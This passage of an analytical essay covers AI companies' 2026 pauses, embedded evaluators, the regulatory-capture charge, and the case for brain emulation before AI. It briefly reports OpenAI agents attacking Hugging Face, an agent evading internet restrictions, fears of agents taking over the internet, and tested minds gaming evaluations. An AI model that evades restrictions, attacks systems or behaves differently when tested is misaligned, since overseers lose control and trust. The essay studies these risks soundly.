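|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning to prepare the latest models for release, and the largest planned run | Other research and existing products | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | OpenAI, since it had not yet promised to admit embedded evaluators |
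| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Under two months for at least part of the work | OpenAI, and evaluators if they had enough access |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned October release | Development of its successor | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | Anyone could see that the release did not happen, but not why |
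| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pre-training of the next model, and general release of new advanced models | Smaller research projects, and updates to Fable and Mythos during the autumn | At least six weeks for pre-training | Anthropic, and embedded evaluators if they had enough access |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | Safety and security research with that model | 14 days per model | As above |

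All of these measures were short, and the companies chose when each would end. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described "costly delays" to launches, but also that Anthropic had kept updating its best models during the autumn, so customers might not have noticed a pause.

Outsiders could not easily check the measures either. A data centre uses electricity whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so satellite images can't show which it is doing. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem by working inside the company, with offices, badges and company laptops, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. But Mowshowitz writes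 that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

Companies are less willing to hold back when they can't verify what their rivals are doing. In November, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI can't tell whether Anthropic has stopped pre-training, and Anthropic can't tell what OpenAI is training, so each has to rely on the other's word when deciding how long to wait.

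### Why the companies moved

The arguments about catastrophic risk can't by themselves explain when Amodei asked for a slowdown. He had known them for more than a decade, during which he helped build several of the most capable models in the world. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Business Standard reports that he was by then already asking for mandatory testing and for government powers to restrict dangerous models. He didn't ask for a slowdown until September.

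Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind in the meantime. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. His account is plausible, though the second reason also serves his interests because it concerns a rival's failure. But he also said that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every company should act as if the attack had been its own.

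OpenAI's pauses support the same conclusion. The company first paused within weeks of the attack, and did so again days after an agent evaded its internet restrictions. Even before July, its leaders could have explained why such incidents might happen, but they stopped work only after the incidents occurred.

The effect of staff pressure is harder to assess. Jacob Coxon's warning when he left Anthropic came only days before Amodei's September essay, and The Week reports that one of his posts had over 172 million views. That attention must have made it harder for the companies to stay silent. But if pacing had been a primary topic inside OpenAI for weeks, the executives were already considering it when Coxon resigned. The Axios report about alarmed employees appeared six days before Amodei announced the delay in pre-training. Since that training was due to begin in November, Anthropic had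 probably decided to postpone it before the report came out.

Employees may have more influence through the jobs they accept. Amodei says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but suspects some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Either way, a company is more likely to copy a safety practice that attracts candidates than one that slows down all its work.

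The arguments probably did matter, because they helped people interpret the incident. Someone with no theory of AI risk could see the attack as an embarrassing security failure that did little damage. Amodei saw a system with dangerous goals that happened to be too weak to do serious harm, and asked what a stronger one would do. Trump and Vance heard about the same events and did not draw that conclusion. The comparison is imperfect because their interests also differ from Amodei's, but it suggests that years of outreach may have worked mainly by preparing people to take an incident seriously.

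Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, so the company's caution did not obviously deter investors. However, Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell after he wrote that Anthropic was using Claude to help replace outside software with its own. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because they expected Claude to take over those companies' business.

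### The charge of regulatory capture

The main objection to the companies' requests is that they would profit from the rules. In regulatory capture, an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, often by keeping out competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused Anthropic of this in 2025 while he was a White House adviser, saying the company used fear to get the rules it wanted. In November 2026 he called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture. He said that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", as quoted in Ya Libnan's reprint, and that the plan would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

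His point about fixed costs is correct. If the rules cost every company $100 million a year, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic would together pay $200 million, or about 0.2 per cent of their combined annual revenue of $105 billion. A start-up with a revenue of $200 million would pay half of it. Others shared his suspicion. The Week quotes *National Review* as "suspicious of early movers who call for government regulation", and Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?* reports that the requests reminded Vance of a Trojan horse.

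Sacks's point about small models is weaker, because Amodei limits his principles to companies at or near the frontier. They would not cover a business that adapts a small model for its own invoices. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. This is a fair worry, but it undermines the defence based on Amodei's limits, because if regulators extended the rules to small models, the costs would fall on the companies Sacks wants to protect.

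The economist Alex Tabarrok argues instead that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while the public, which is largely wary of AI companies, is watching this debate. That makes it harder to slip in a rule that helps only the largest firms, although lobbyists often do their most important work on details the public never reads.

The details of Amodei's proposal give mixed evidence about Anthropic's motives. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed the rules. A company that only wanted protection would presumably ask for a single national rule and a shield against lawsuits. But in October 2026 somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that one of the company's leading lobbyists then publicly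 promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. Anthropic may have taken its later position because the earlier one had become public.

Sacks's accusation is about motives, but a rule that helps its sponsor can also help everyone else. Large airlines can afford safety inspections more easily than small ones, and passengers still benefit from the inspections. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage to large companies by exempting small models below a set capability, or by charging the largest developers a fee to fund the evaluators. They could also start with a rule that would mainly burden the leaders, such as the 60- to 90-day wait, which wouldn't delay companies without a frontier model.

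## The argument for developing brain emulation before AI

Appeals to AI companies have mostly been to stop building AI, build it more slowly, or take more care. Some researchers have instead wanted brain emulation to arrive first. They argue that copies of human minds, running as software, would be safer than an AI built from scratch, and could then help make that AI safe. This is an ambitious example of differential technological development, and some of the best objections to it come from the people who proposed it.

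### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how a brain emulation might be made. Making one requires scanning a brain, interpreting the scan, and running a simulation. The roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing discussed what was still needed.

The scan would probably destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Most of the workshop's participants thought the images would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across.

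Software would then correct distortions in the images, trace every nerve cell from one slice to the next, and identify the synapses, the junctions where cells pass signals to each other. It would also have to infer how strongly each synapse acts, which is harder because an image shows a synapse's shape but not its behaviour. The result would be a database of the brain's parts and connections.

Finally, a computer would use the database and a mathematical model of nerve cells to calculate how each part changes over time. The emulation would also need a simulated or robotic body and something to see and hear, since people deprived of sensation and movement think and perceive less well within a few days.

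A human brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells and 10¹⁵ connections. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of when each cell fires would need about 10¹⁸ calculations per second to run at normal speed. Adding the electrical state of each part of each cell raises the figure to 10²², and adding the cells' chemistry raises it to 10²⁵. Most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie in this range. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the electrical model is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

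Emulating a brain would not require understanding how it produces intelligence, just as someone can copy out a book in a language they can't read if they recognise the letters. But it would require knowing which details to copy. The roadmap assumes that the brain's details stop mattering below some scale, and if they don't, emulation may be impossible. A complete map of the brain's wiring would not be enough. Biologists published the wiring of a small worm's 302 nerve cells in 1986, but more than 20 years later they still lacked the detailed electrical measurements needed to emulate it.

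### Why emulations might make AI safer

In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon sets out the case for developing brain emulation before AI. She worked at the Singularity Institute and prepared the talk with Carl Shulman, who had also worked on the institute's 2010 paper and *Racing to the Precipice*.

Salamon expected that a world with emulations would either go on to build advanced AI or find a lasting way to stop research. If human researchers can design advanced AI, emulated researchers can design it faster. She considered the present world unstable too, since it could end in extinction, totalitarian rule, or a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Developing emulation first is therefore worthwhile only if it makes a good outcome more likely.

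Her first reason is that emulations would have human values. She compares designing an AI that keeps people alive to threading a needle. An accurate copy of a person would already care about people, without anyone having to write down what that means.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that learns and behaves as humans generally do from one that recognisably reproduces a particular person. Only the second kind lets a project choose somebody trustworthy and expect that person's character to survive the scan. Even then, a person who is kind and sensible in ordinary life might not stay that way, because nobody has ever lived as a program that thinks far faster than everyone else and can edit its own mind.

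The second reason is that people could prepare for emulations before they existed. Nobody can study the psychology of an AI that nobody has designed, but there is plenty of evidence about how humans behave. In the 2011 conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon suggests using this evidence to decide whom to scan and to design institutions in which emulations benefit most from behaving well.

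A project could also test emulations in ways that are impossible with a biological person. It could start the same saved copy a hundred times, offer it a different bribe each time, and keep only the copies of people who always refused. It could then give those emulations narrow jobs and watch them closely. Salamon mentions Foucault's Panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance, and admits that this is dystopian and that moral objections might prevent it. A clever emulation might guess that it was being tested and behave accordingly, as Yudkowsky and colleagues feared an AI would. But the testers would at least know more about how people pretend than about how an unfamiliar AI might.

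Salamon also expected emulations to cooperate more easily, because many copies of one person would have less to disagree about than the same number of strangers. Emulations might take a longer view because they could live indefinitely, and they might take warnings about new technology more seriously because they would have lived through a radical change.

Other supporters have added that emulations could supervise AI systems at closer to the systems' own speed. If emulations did much of the work that companies wanted from AI, companies would have less reason to build AI quickly. However, an economy full of emulated workers would probably grow very fast, so it might spend more on AI in total even if it spent a smaller share of its income.

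### Four years of lead

The argument depends most on the speed of emulations. In a race, a leader that stops to make its AI safe uses up its lead. Salamon points out that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build an atomic bomb. If a leader with a similar advantage first developed emulations that ran a thousand times faster than a biological brain, the emulations would experience 4,000 years before the runner-up caught up, and could spend that time designing safety measures. At a hundredfold speed-up, they would have 400 years.

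Shorter leads would also become useful. At a thousandfold speed-up, a three-month lead would amount to 250 years of research. A company that could not pause for a year without being overtaken might then complete more than a human lifetime of safety research before its rivals caught up.

But the calculation assumes plenty of spare hardware. With the least demanding of the three models, one emulation running at a thousand times normal speed needs 10²¹ calculations per second. An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI, so one emulated researcher would need about a million chips, more than half the number OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The electrical model would need ten thousand times as many. Better algorithms might reduce these figures greatly, but at today's prices nobody could run a research institute of such emulations.

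Distance would be another constraint. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the computers running an emulation at normal speed should be no more than 300 kilometres apart, because a signal takes about a millisecond to cross the brain and light travels 300 kilometres in that time. For an emulation running a thousand times faster, the limit would be about 300 metres.

The same roadmap suggests that society may not get both fast emulations and time to prepare for them. If computing power is the last obstacle, scientists will emulate larger and larger animals as hardware improves, and society will see human emulation coming. But the first human emulations will probably run slower than human brains. If the last obstacle is instead scanning resolution or understanding nerve cells, there may be plenty of hardware by the time someone overcomes it. Emulations could then be fast almost from the start,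 but they might arrive so suddenly that few institutions would be ready.

Thinking faster also wouldn't speed up the rest of the world. For an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human, a one-day experiment would seem to take nearly three years. Salamon thinks this would help safety, because researchers with plenty of time to think and relatively slow computers would have reason to seek a deep understanding of AI instead of relying on huge amounts of hardware. Yudkowsky had joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. This decline would stop for emulations whose minds sped up along with their computers.

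The extra years help only if careful people get more of them than careless people do, and emulation would give AI developers as much extra time as safety researchers. Critics concluded that emulation would only speed up the existing race unless safety researchers somehow controlled most of the emulations.

Supporters answered that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, so a careful group would need a very large advantage to win a direct race to AI, but would only need to finish first in a race to emulation. They added that a group with the only emulations would already have most of the power that AI could give it, so it would have less reason to hurry. These are good reasons for a careful group to want to win the race to emulation, but they don't make it more likely to win.

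### Misuse and competition

Salamon thought emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, but she described several ways it could make them worse. A government could save a copy of a loyal official and restore it whenever the official began to have doubts. A group of copies of one person could take over through economic power or by hacking other people's hardware, and might then invent AI under worse conditions than today's.

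The methods that make emulations more productive would also endanger their values. Researchers could try small changes to an emulated brain, as evolution does to biological ones, and copy the version that worked best across all the available hardware. Minds edited this way could quickly become inhuman.

This could happen without a tyrant. Suppose companies compete by running emulations, and a version that cares less about friendship gets slightly more work done. Companies that refuse to use it will lose business to those that do, and after many such changes the emulated workers may have little left of the values that made emulation attractive. Salamon recommends Bostrom's earlier essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, on how competition might separate job skills from the other parts of a human mind.

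Some people object to emulation even if it would make AI safer. If emulations can suffer, someone cruel could make thousands of copies of a person and torment them on a private computer. People who give this risk great weight want emulation research to slow down. Supporters reply that the danger would give society a reason to police large computers more strictly, which might also help to control AI. That is possible, but such policing would work only if the authorities could find the computers.

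Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation depends on computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, the study of mathematical models of nervous systems. Hardware is hard to influence because its market is so large. Imaging can be automated, and she thought that computational neuroscience, the most likely bottleneck, could use more funding. But progress in all three would also speed up brain-inspired AI, so funding them might make AI arrive sooner.

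### An informal poll and a workshop

The idea was popular among people who had thought about it. Salamon reports that in an informal poll at a workshop at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the "vast majority" believed that emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. She gives no number, and the poll didn't cover what anyone should do about it. Sandberg had presented his roadmap at the summit, and Reason, an American magazine, reported his prediction that people would end up with uploaded humans unless AI arrived first.

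A second workshop discussed that question for two days after the 2011 summit. The Singularity Institute's report on it gives a roughly 14 per cent chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch came first. The participants' best guess was nonetheless that humanity should not speed up the technologies behind emulation.

The deciding consideration was time to prepare. More work on emulation would, if anything, shorten it by bringing superintelligence sooner, either through emulations or through brain-inspired AI, which, according to the report, would probably come first. Less time seemed likely to lower the chance of a good outcome. A reader pointed out that by the same reasoning nobody should speed up ordinary AI research either, and the institute agreed.

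The 14 per cent figure is a small group's estimate, and the institute admitted that its way of collecting opinions had many shortcomings. Some readers thought the figure far too optimistic and wondered whether it included outcomes that were only partly good. But the workshop's advice doesn't depend on the exact figure, and it shows that someone can think emulation is the safer technology and still not want to fund it.

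Researchers in Oxford and at the Singularity Institute also mostly agreed that it would be better for emulations to come before AI, although they thought further analysis might change their minds. They were much less sure that accelerating emulation was the best use of additional money. One reason was that the theory needed for safe AI might take decades to develop, with no way to speed it up, in which case it would be wiser to start on that.

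### Two dangerous transitions

Bostrom raised another objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If AI comes first, humanity has to get through one dangerous transition, but if emulation comes first, it will most likely have to get through two, the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of AI. The risk of developing AI first should therefore be compared with the combined risk of both transitions, not with the risk of emulation alone.

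Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 70 per cent chance of getting through the arrival of emulations safely. Emulation first then beats the workshop's 14 per cent if the later arrival of AI has more than a 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 per cent chance of going well. That condition isn't very demanding if thousands of fast, careful researchers are helping. But someone who gives AI an 80 per cent chance of going well without emulation first should reject emulation first, because its overall chance of success is at most 70 per cent, even if the later AI transition is perfectly safe.

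The argument for emulation is strongest for people who are very pessimistic about AI. They have less to lose from an extra danger and more to gain from anything that makes the AI transition easier. Many supporters of emulation were this pessimistic, and the same reasoning would not persuade an AI developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent.

### How much spillover cancels the gain

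Even if developing emulation first would clearly be better, an attempt to bring that about will usually fail. At an Oxford conference in 2011, 32 people said what form the first human-level machine intelligence would most likely take. Eight chose something extremely close to biology, such as an emulation, 12 chose a design substantially inspired by the brain, and 12 chose a completely artificial one. After the rapid progress of deep learning, a one-in-four estimate that emulation will come first would now seem very high.

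The following example uses the 14 per cent from the workshop, and all its other figures are invented. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 25 per cent if emulation comes first, a figure that already allows for both transitions. Suppose also that emulation has a 5 per cent chance of coming first without special effort, and that a large research programme would raise this to 10 per cent.

1. Without the programme, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.05 × 25 + 0.95 × 14 = 14.55 per cent.
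2. With it, and with no side effects, the chance is 0.10 × 25 + 0.90 × 14 = 15.1 per cent, a gain of about half a percentage point.
3. Now suppose that the programme's discoveries also help people build brain-inspired AI, and that this lowers the chance of success when AI comes first. The gain disappears once that chance falls to (14.55 − 2.5) ÷ 0.90, or about 13.4 per cent.

A fall from 14 to 13.4 per cent is enough because AI still comes first nine times out of ten. The programme changes the order in only 5 per cent of cases, but its side effects can do harm in the other 90 per cent. The threshold depends on how much the programme can achieve:

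| Chance that emulation comes first | Success if it does | AI-first success at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 5% to 6% | 25% | 13.9% |
| Rises from 5% to 10% | 25% | 13.4% |
| Rises from 5% to 10% | 50% | 12.0% |
| Rises from 5% to 30% | 25% | 10.1% |

A small programme can therefore tolerate hardly any spillover, while one that made emulation a serious competitor to AI could tolerate quite a lot. This favours either a very large effort or none, but a larger effort would probably also produce more spillover.

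Losing time to prepare for AI would reduce the same margin. If the programme brought AI forward by a year, the lost preparation might cut the chance of AI-first success by a twentieth, to 13.3 per cent. In the main example, that would make the programme slightly harmful, even if the brain research made AI no more dangerous in any other way.

### Stopping partway

More recent critics argue that a research programme is likely to get only partway to emulation and that this is the worst result. Although a finished emulation might help to make AI safe, an unfinished one leaves behind parts that AI developers can use without copying anybody's values, such as an accurate model of how a group of nerve cells learns. On this view, solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem does harm.

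Partial results are likely because some features of the brain are much harder to copy than others. Fast electrical signals are easier to record than slow chemical changes inside a cell, and parts with a regular structure are easier to model than irregular ones. Progress on the easy features may produce a capable system long before anyone can reproduce the rest, which may include whatever makes a person kind or keeps them sane.

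Sandberg and Bostrom give this objection some support, although they were not arguing against emulation. Their milestones include partial emulations of systems such as the retina, followed by whole emulations of a worm, an insect and a mouse. They also say that efficient simulations of the small circuits in the brain's outer layer and their learning rules could help AI. All these steps would come before the first human emulation.

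Supporters reply that researchers could copy the brain without trying to understand it, for example by mapping its wiring without studying its learning rules. This would probably be safer than trying to discover those rules, but it may not be enough to produce an emulation. Researchers need models of small pieces of the brain to check whether their scans contain the right information. A method for copying a whole brain would also let other people copy one useful part of it.

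An emulation that copied only the brain's electrical activity, and left out the slow processes that change nerve cells, might behave like a person for about 30 seconds. But it could not form lasting memories or learn a new idea, so it would be of little use for years of safety research.

A programme could fill such gaps with machine learning, by training the unknown parts until the whole system worked. This would reproduce capabilities more reliably than human values, because many learning rules might solve a mathematics problem but only some would also preserve a person's conscience. An emulation repaired this way could seem human at first and become less so as it learned, which removes much of the reason for preferring it to AI.

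Keeping the research secret until the emulation worked would reduce the spillover. But the project would need experts from many fields over many years, and they could leave and take what they knew with them. The project would also lose the help of outside scientists, whose criticism it would need to tell a faithful copy of a mind from a subtly damaged one.

People also disagree about how useful partial results would be to AI developers. Among researchers discussing this in the early 2010s, those who knew the most neurobiology generally thought it would be hard to get brain-inspired AI from a partial emulation, and those who knew the least thought it would be easiest. AI has also borrowed little from detailed brain research in recent years. The critics reply that neuroscientists have not yet learned enough for there to be much to borrow. They may be right, but if so, neither side can use past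 experience to estimate how large the spillover would be.

The spillover could also shrink if AI developers discover equally powerful methods without studying the brain, since emulation research will then have little to add. By then, however, emulation will have less chance of coming first. If a programme could raise that chance only from 1 to 2 per cent, with the other numbers in the example unchanged, the gain would be cancelled by a fall of just over a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of success if AI comes first.

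## Whether work with brain emulation researchers can still help

Whether it still makes sense to work with emulation researchers depends largely on how close they are to emulating a human. If they have almost no chance of finishing before AI developers do, even slight spillover cancels the benefit.

### Maps, recordings and models

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. These researchers record the activity of living brains, map the wiring of dead ones, and build models that fit both. The table combines figures from that report with some from *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by the report's project lead, Schons.

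| Animal | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten whole nervous systems | About half, for a few minutes | Crawling and other basic behaviour |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brains imaged, with reconstruction under way | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch every signal | Some eye movements and swimming responses |
| Fruit fly | Whole brains | Tens of thousands | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
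| Mouse | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Patches of the visual cortex |
| Human | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients | Simplified neurons with mostly guessed wiring |

The largest complete map listed here covers a male fruit fly's central nervous system, which has about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). The mouse sample has about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The human sample has about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked only 104 of them.

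Mapping costs have fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that they will fall to about $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $86 billion.

The models are less complete than the maps. In 2024 a team at Berkeley published a model of the whole fly brain. When they stimulated its taste neurons with simulated sugar, the activity that spread through the wiring roughly matched recordings from real flies. But they silenced most of the model so that it would not interfere, and it could not fly or learn. Models of the mouse cover a column of the visual cortex. Schons gives its size as 50,000 neurons, while the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives 230,000. Even the larger figure is about 0.3 per cent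 of a mouse's brain.

Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, at 1/120 of normal speed. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell. This is evidence that computers can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but the simulation did not copy anyone's brain.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, Michael Andregg, who runs the start-up Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video of the virtual fly rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Eon had connected the 2024 brain model to a virtual body that engineers in Lausanne built. Philip Shiu, who led the work on that model, is a senior scientist at Eon and co-wrote the 2025 report.

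Andregg claimed that the fly's behaviour was 91 per cent accurate, but Eon's evidence was a blog post and some social media messages. Shahab Bakhtiari, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, said the blog post was not enough to validate the claims, and Alexander Bates of Harvard had expected a detailed account of the method (Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), which relays interviews by The Verge). The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that Eon published the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, which was the only new part.

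The missing part matters because software for a virtual body may coordinate the legs by itself, and lifelike movement would then be weak evidence about the brain. Libero's *Il cervello di un moscerino “trasferito” su un chip* notes that no peer-reviewed study had confirmed that the behaviour came from the wiring alone.

More virtual flies appeared that autumn, after the release of the male fly's map, and some seemed to play video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). Most of the demonstrations he could examine did not cover the full path from sensation to movement, and one fly that played a rhythm game had trained on a single track and made little use of its vision.

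Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Schons thinks that even an accurate emulation of a fly or fish larva is three to eight years away, so Eon's date is better read as a goal than a forecast.

### How long AI would have to wait

If the fly or fish emulation works, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He admits the human emulation could easily take another 20 to 50 years. The cost is equally uncertain, since he calculates elsewhere in the essay that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. The Allen Institute also thinks human emulation is a few decades away, but its forecast isn't independent because one of its scientists co-wrote the 2025 report.

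Others have been more optimistic. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that supports early-stage technology, brought 30 researchers to Oxfordshire in May 2023 and about 60 to Berkeley a year later to discuss emulation and AI safety. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records that Robert McIntyre, who runs a brain-preservation company, thought someone might upload a human brain within five years. One group there expected to need 50 years for a complete model that included the brain's non-neuronal cells. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) gives the second meeting's ballpark estimate for a detailed human emulation as ten years and $2–4 billion.

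*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes that AGI will arrive within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. The researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. The table shows how long AI would have to be delayed to arrive at the same time as the first human emulation, taking Schons's late 2040s as 2048.

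| If AI would arrive in | Emulation in 2034 (Berkeley workshop) | Emulation in 2048 (Schons) | Emulation in 2068 (Schons, 20 years late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 3 years | 17 years | 37 years |
| 2036 | None | 12 years | 32 years |
| 2042 | None | 6 years | 26 years |

A delay of 12 years is about a hundred times the six-week minimum by which Anthropic postponed its pre-training in November 2026. The emulations would also need time to do their safety research after they arrived.

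The first brain emulations might not be the kind that supporters had in mind. Schons expects them to combine data from many brains instead of preserving one person's memories and personality. If so, a project could not choose one trustworthy person to scan.

They also wouldn't be as fast. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100 chips, mainly to hold its synapses in memory, and would cost $40,000 an hour to run. OpenAI's entire computing power at the end of 2025 could have run 87 emulations. The chips would have to exchange results after every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At five times normal speed, they would have 20 microseconds for each step, and the calculation alone would take about 11. At ten times normal speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculation needs.

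At five times normal speed, a three-month lead would give an emulated researcher 15 months to work, compared with 250 years at a thousand times normal speed. The author made these estimates with an AI model's help, and better chips or networks would change them, but only an enormous improvement would restore the original argument.

According to *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Jaan Tallinn questioned whether emulation could help people keep up with AI, since little could have kept horses competitive with cars. He raised this doubt at a 2019 workshop held by Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation.

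### If AI comes first

Emulation might still be useful after AGI if governments stopped AI from advancing further. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that creating a human emulation would take about a year even with AGI's help, and asks how far spending money now would shorten that time.

Suppose a moratorium has the same small chance h of collapsing each month, and the emulation takes T months. Finishing Δ months sooner makes a difference only if the moratorium would have lasted until the new finishing date but collapsed before the old one. The probability is roughly hΔe^(−hT), which peaks at Δ/(eT) when h = 1/T. The author guesses that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12, so the money would make a difference in at most 0.9 per cent of such moratoriums.

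A billion dollars would save only half a month, because AGI would soon supersede most of the earlier work. The author concludes that $10 million might be worth spending but $1 billion would not be. This conclusion depends on several guesses, including a 1 per cent chance that such a moratorium happens and emulations prove useful during it. Someone who thinks a long moratorium is likely should be willing to spend more.

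### Pay for scanning, not theories

One way to limit spillover is to fund microscopes and wiring maps, and leave theories of how the brain computes to others. The 2019 workshop provides some support for this. Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, opened it by warning that emulation research might reveal the insight needed for superintelligent AI. According to Wiley's summary, Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much, since researchers can copy a brain without understanding its algorithms.

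The Foresight Institute has funded a project of this type by Logan Collins, who wants to enlarge brain tissue with a swelling gel and then image it with X-rays. He thinks a single purpose-built X-ray facility could image a human brain in about a year. Nobody has shown that this method would reveal enough detail, but AI developers would learn little about intelligence from a better microscope.

However, scans aren't enough. Barry Bentley told the 2023 workshop that a synapse connects only about 1 per cent of the pairs of neurons in a worm that are active together. Some of the other pairs may influence each other through chains of neurons, but some probably communicate by chemicals that a wiring map doesn't show. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, which is much closer to a theory of brain computation than scanning is. Dmitri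 Chklovskii of the Simons Foundation presented a model neuron to the 2024 workshop that could be used in a simulated brain. He called it a "Foundational Building Block of Neural Networks" in the title of his talk, and such a building block would interest AI developers too.

Brain maps can also contribute to AI development without a theory of how the brain works. Popular AI recommends the male fly's wiring to AI developers as an architecture to modify and compare with artificial designs. So far, developers seem to have produced mostly jokes with it, such as a fly that trades Bitcoin.

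Emulation research may speed up AI very little overall. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that $100 million of it would bring AI forward by about a day and emulation forward by 0.3 months, or about nine days. By contrast, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* considers such research likely to do humanity great harm. The one-day estimate is an average that includes a small chance of a discovery that would bring AI forward by years, and nobody knows how small that chance is.

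Scanning is the safest part of emulation research to fund, but it will probably improve neuroscience rather than produce an emulation in time to help with AI.

### Agree on what to publish, and warn the others

Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI alignment, told the 2023 workshop that keeping technical insights confidential was an important consideration. A field of 500 people is small enough to reach an agreement, but it depends on sharing. At the 2024 workshop, the technology entrepreneur Juan Benet wanted laboratories to exchange data faster. Medical researchers also want brain maps, and would object if emulation researchers kept them secret because of AI.

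A narrower agreement would have a better chance. Researchers could publish their scans freely but show new models of how neurons learn only to a few colleagues at first, and decide together whether to release them. They would give up little by agreeing to this now, because most whole-brain models don't learn at all. Agreement would be harder to reach once somebody had a working model, since its inventors would want credit for it and AI companies might want to buy it.

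Warning emulation researchers about spillover is easy but probably adds little, because the subject came up at all three workshops. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that up to about 5,000 people work in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. Many of them have probably never considered that their work might speed up AI, so a warning could teach them something. But warning them also carries an attention hazard, because a neuroscientist who hears that a learning rule might lead to AGI may take it to an AI company.

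### Copy behaviour instead of wiring

A cruder emulation might be ready in time even if a detailed one would take too long. The 2023 workshop produced a plan to film and record a mouse throughout its life, train a neural network to behave as the mouse did, and test both on new tasks. The network would not need a map of the brain, though the team wanted to scan the brain afterwards as a check. The team estimated this would cost about $10 million. By 2024 participants were discussing cruder human emulations for $1–2 billion. Rao's report gives a timeline of seven years for these in one place and 20 in another.

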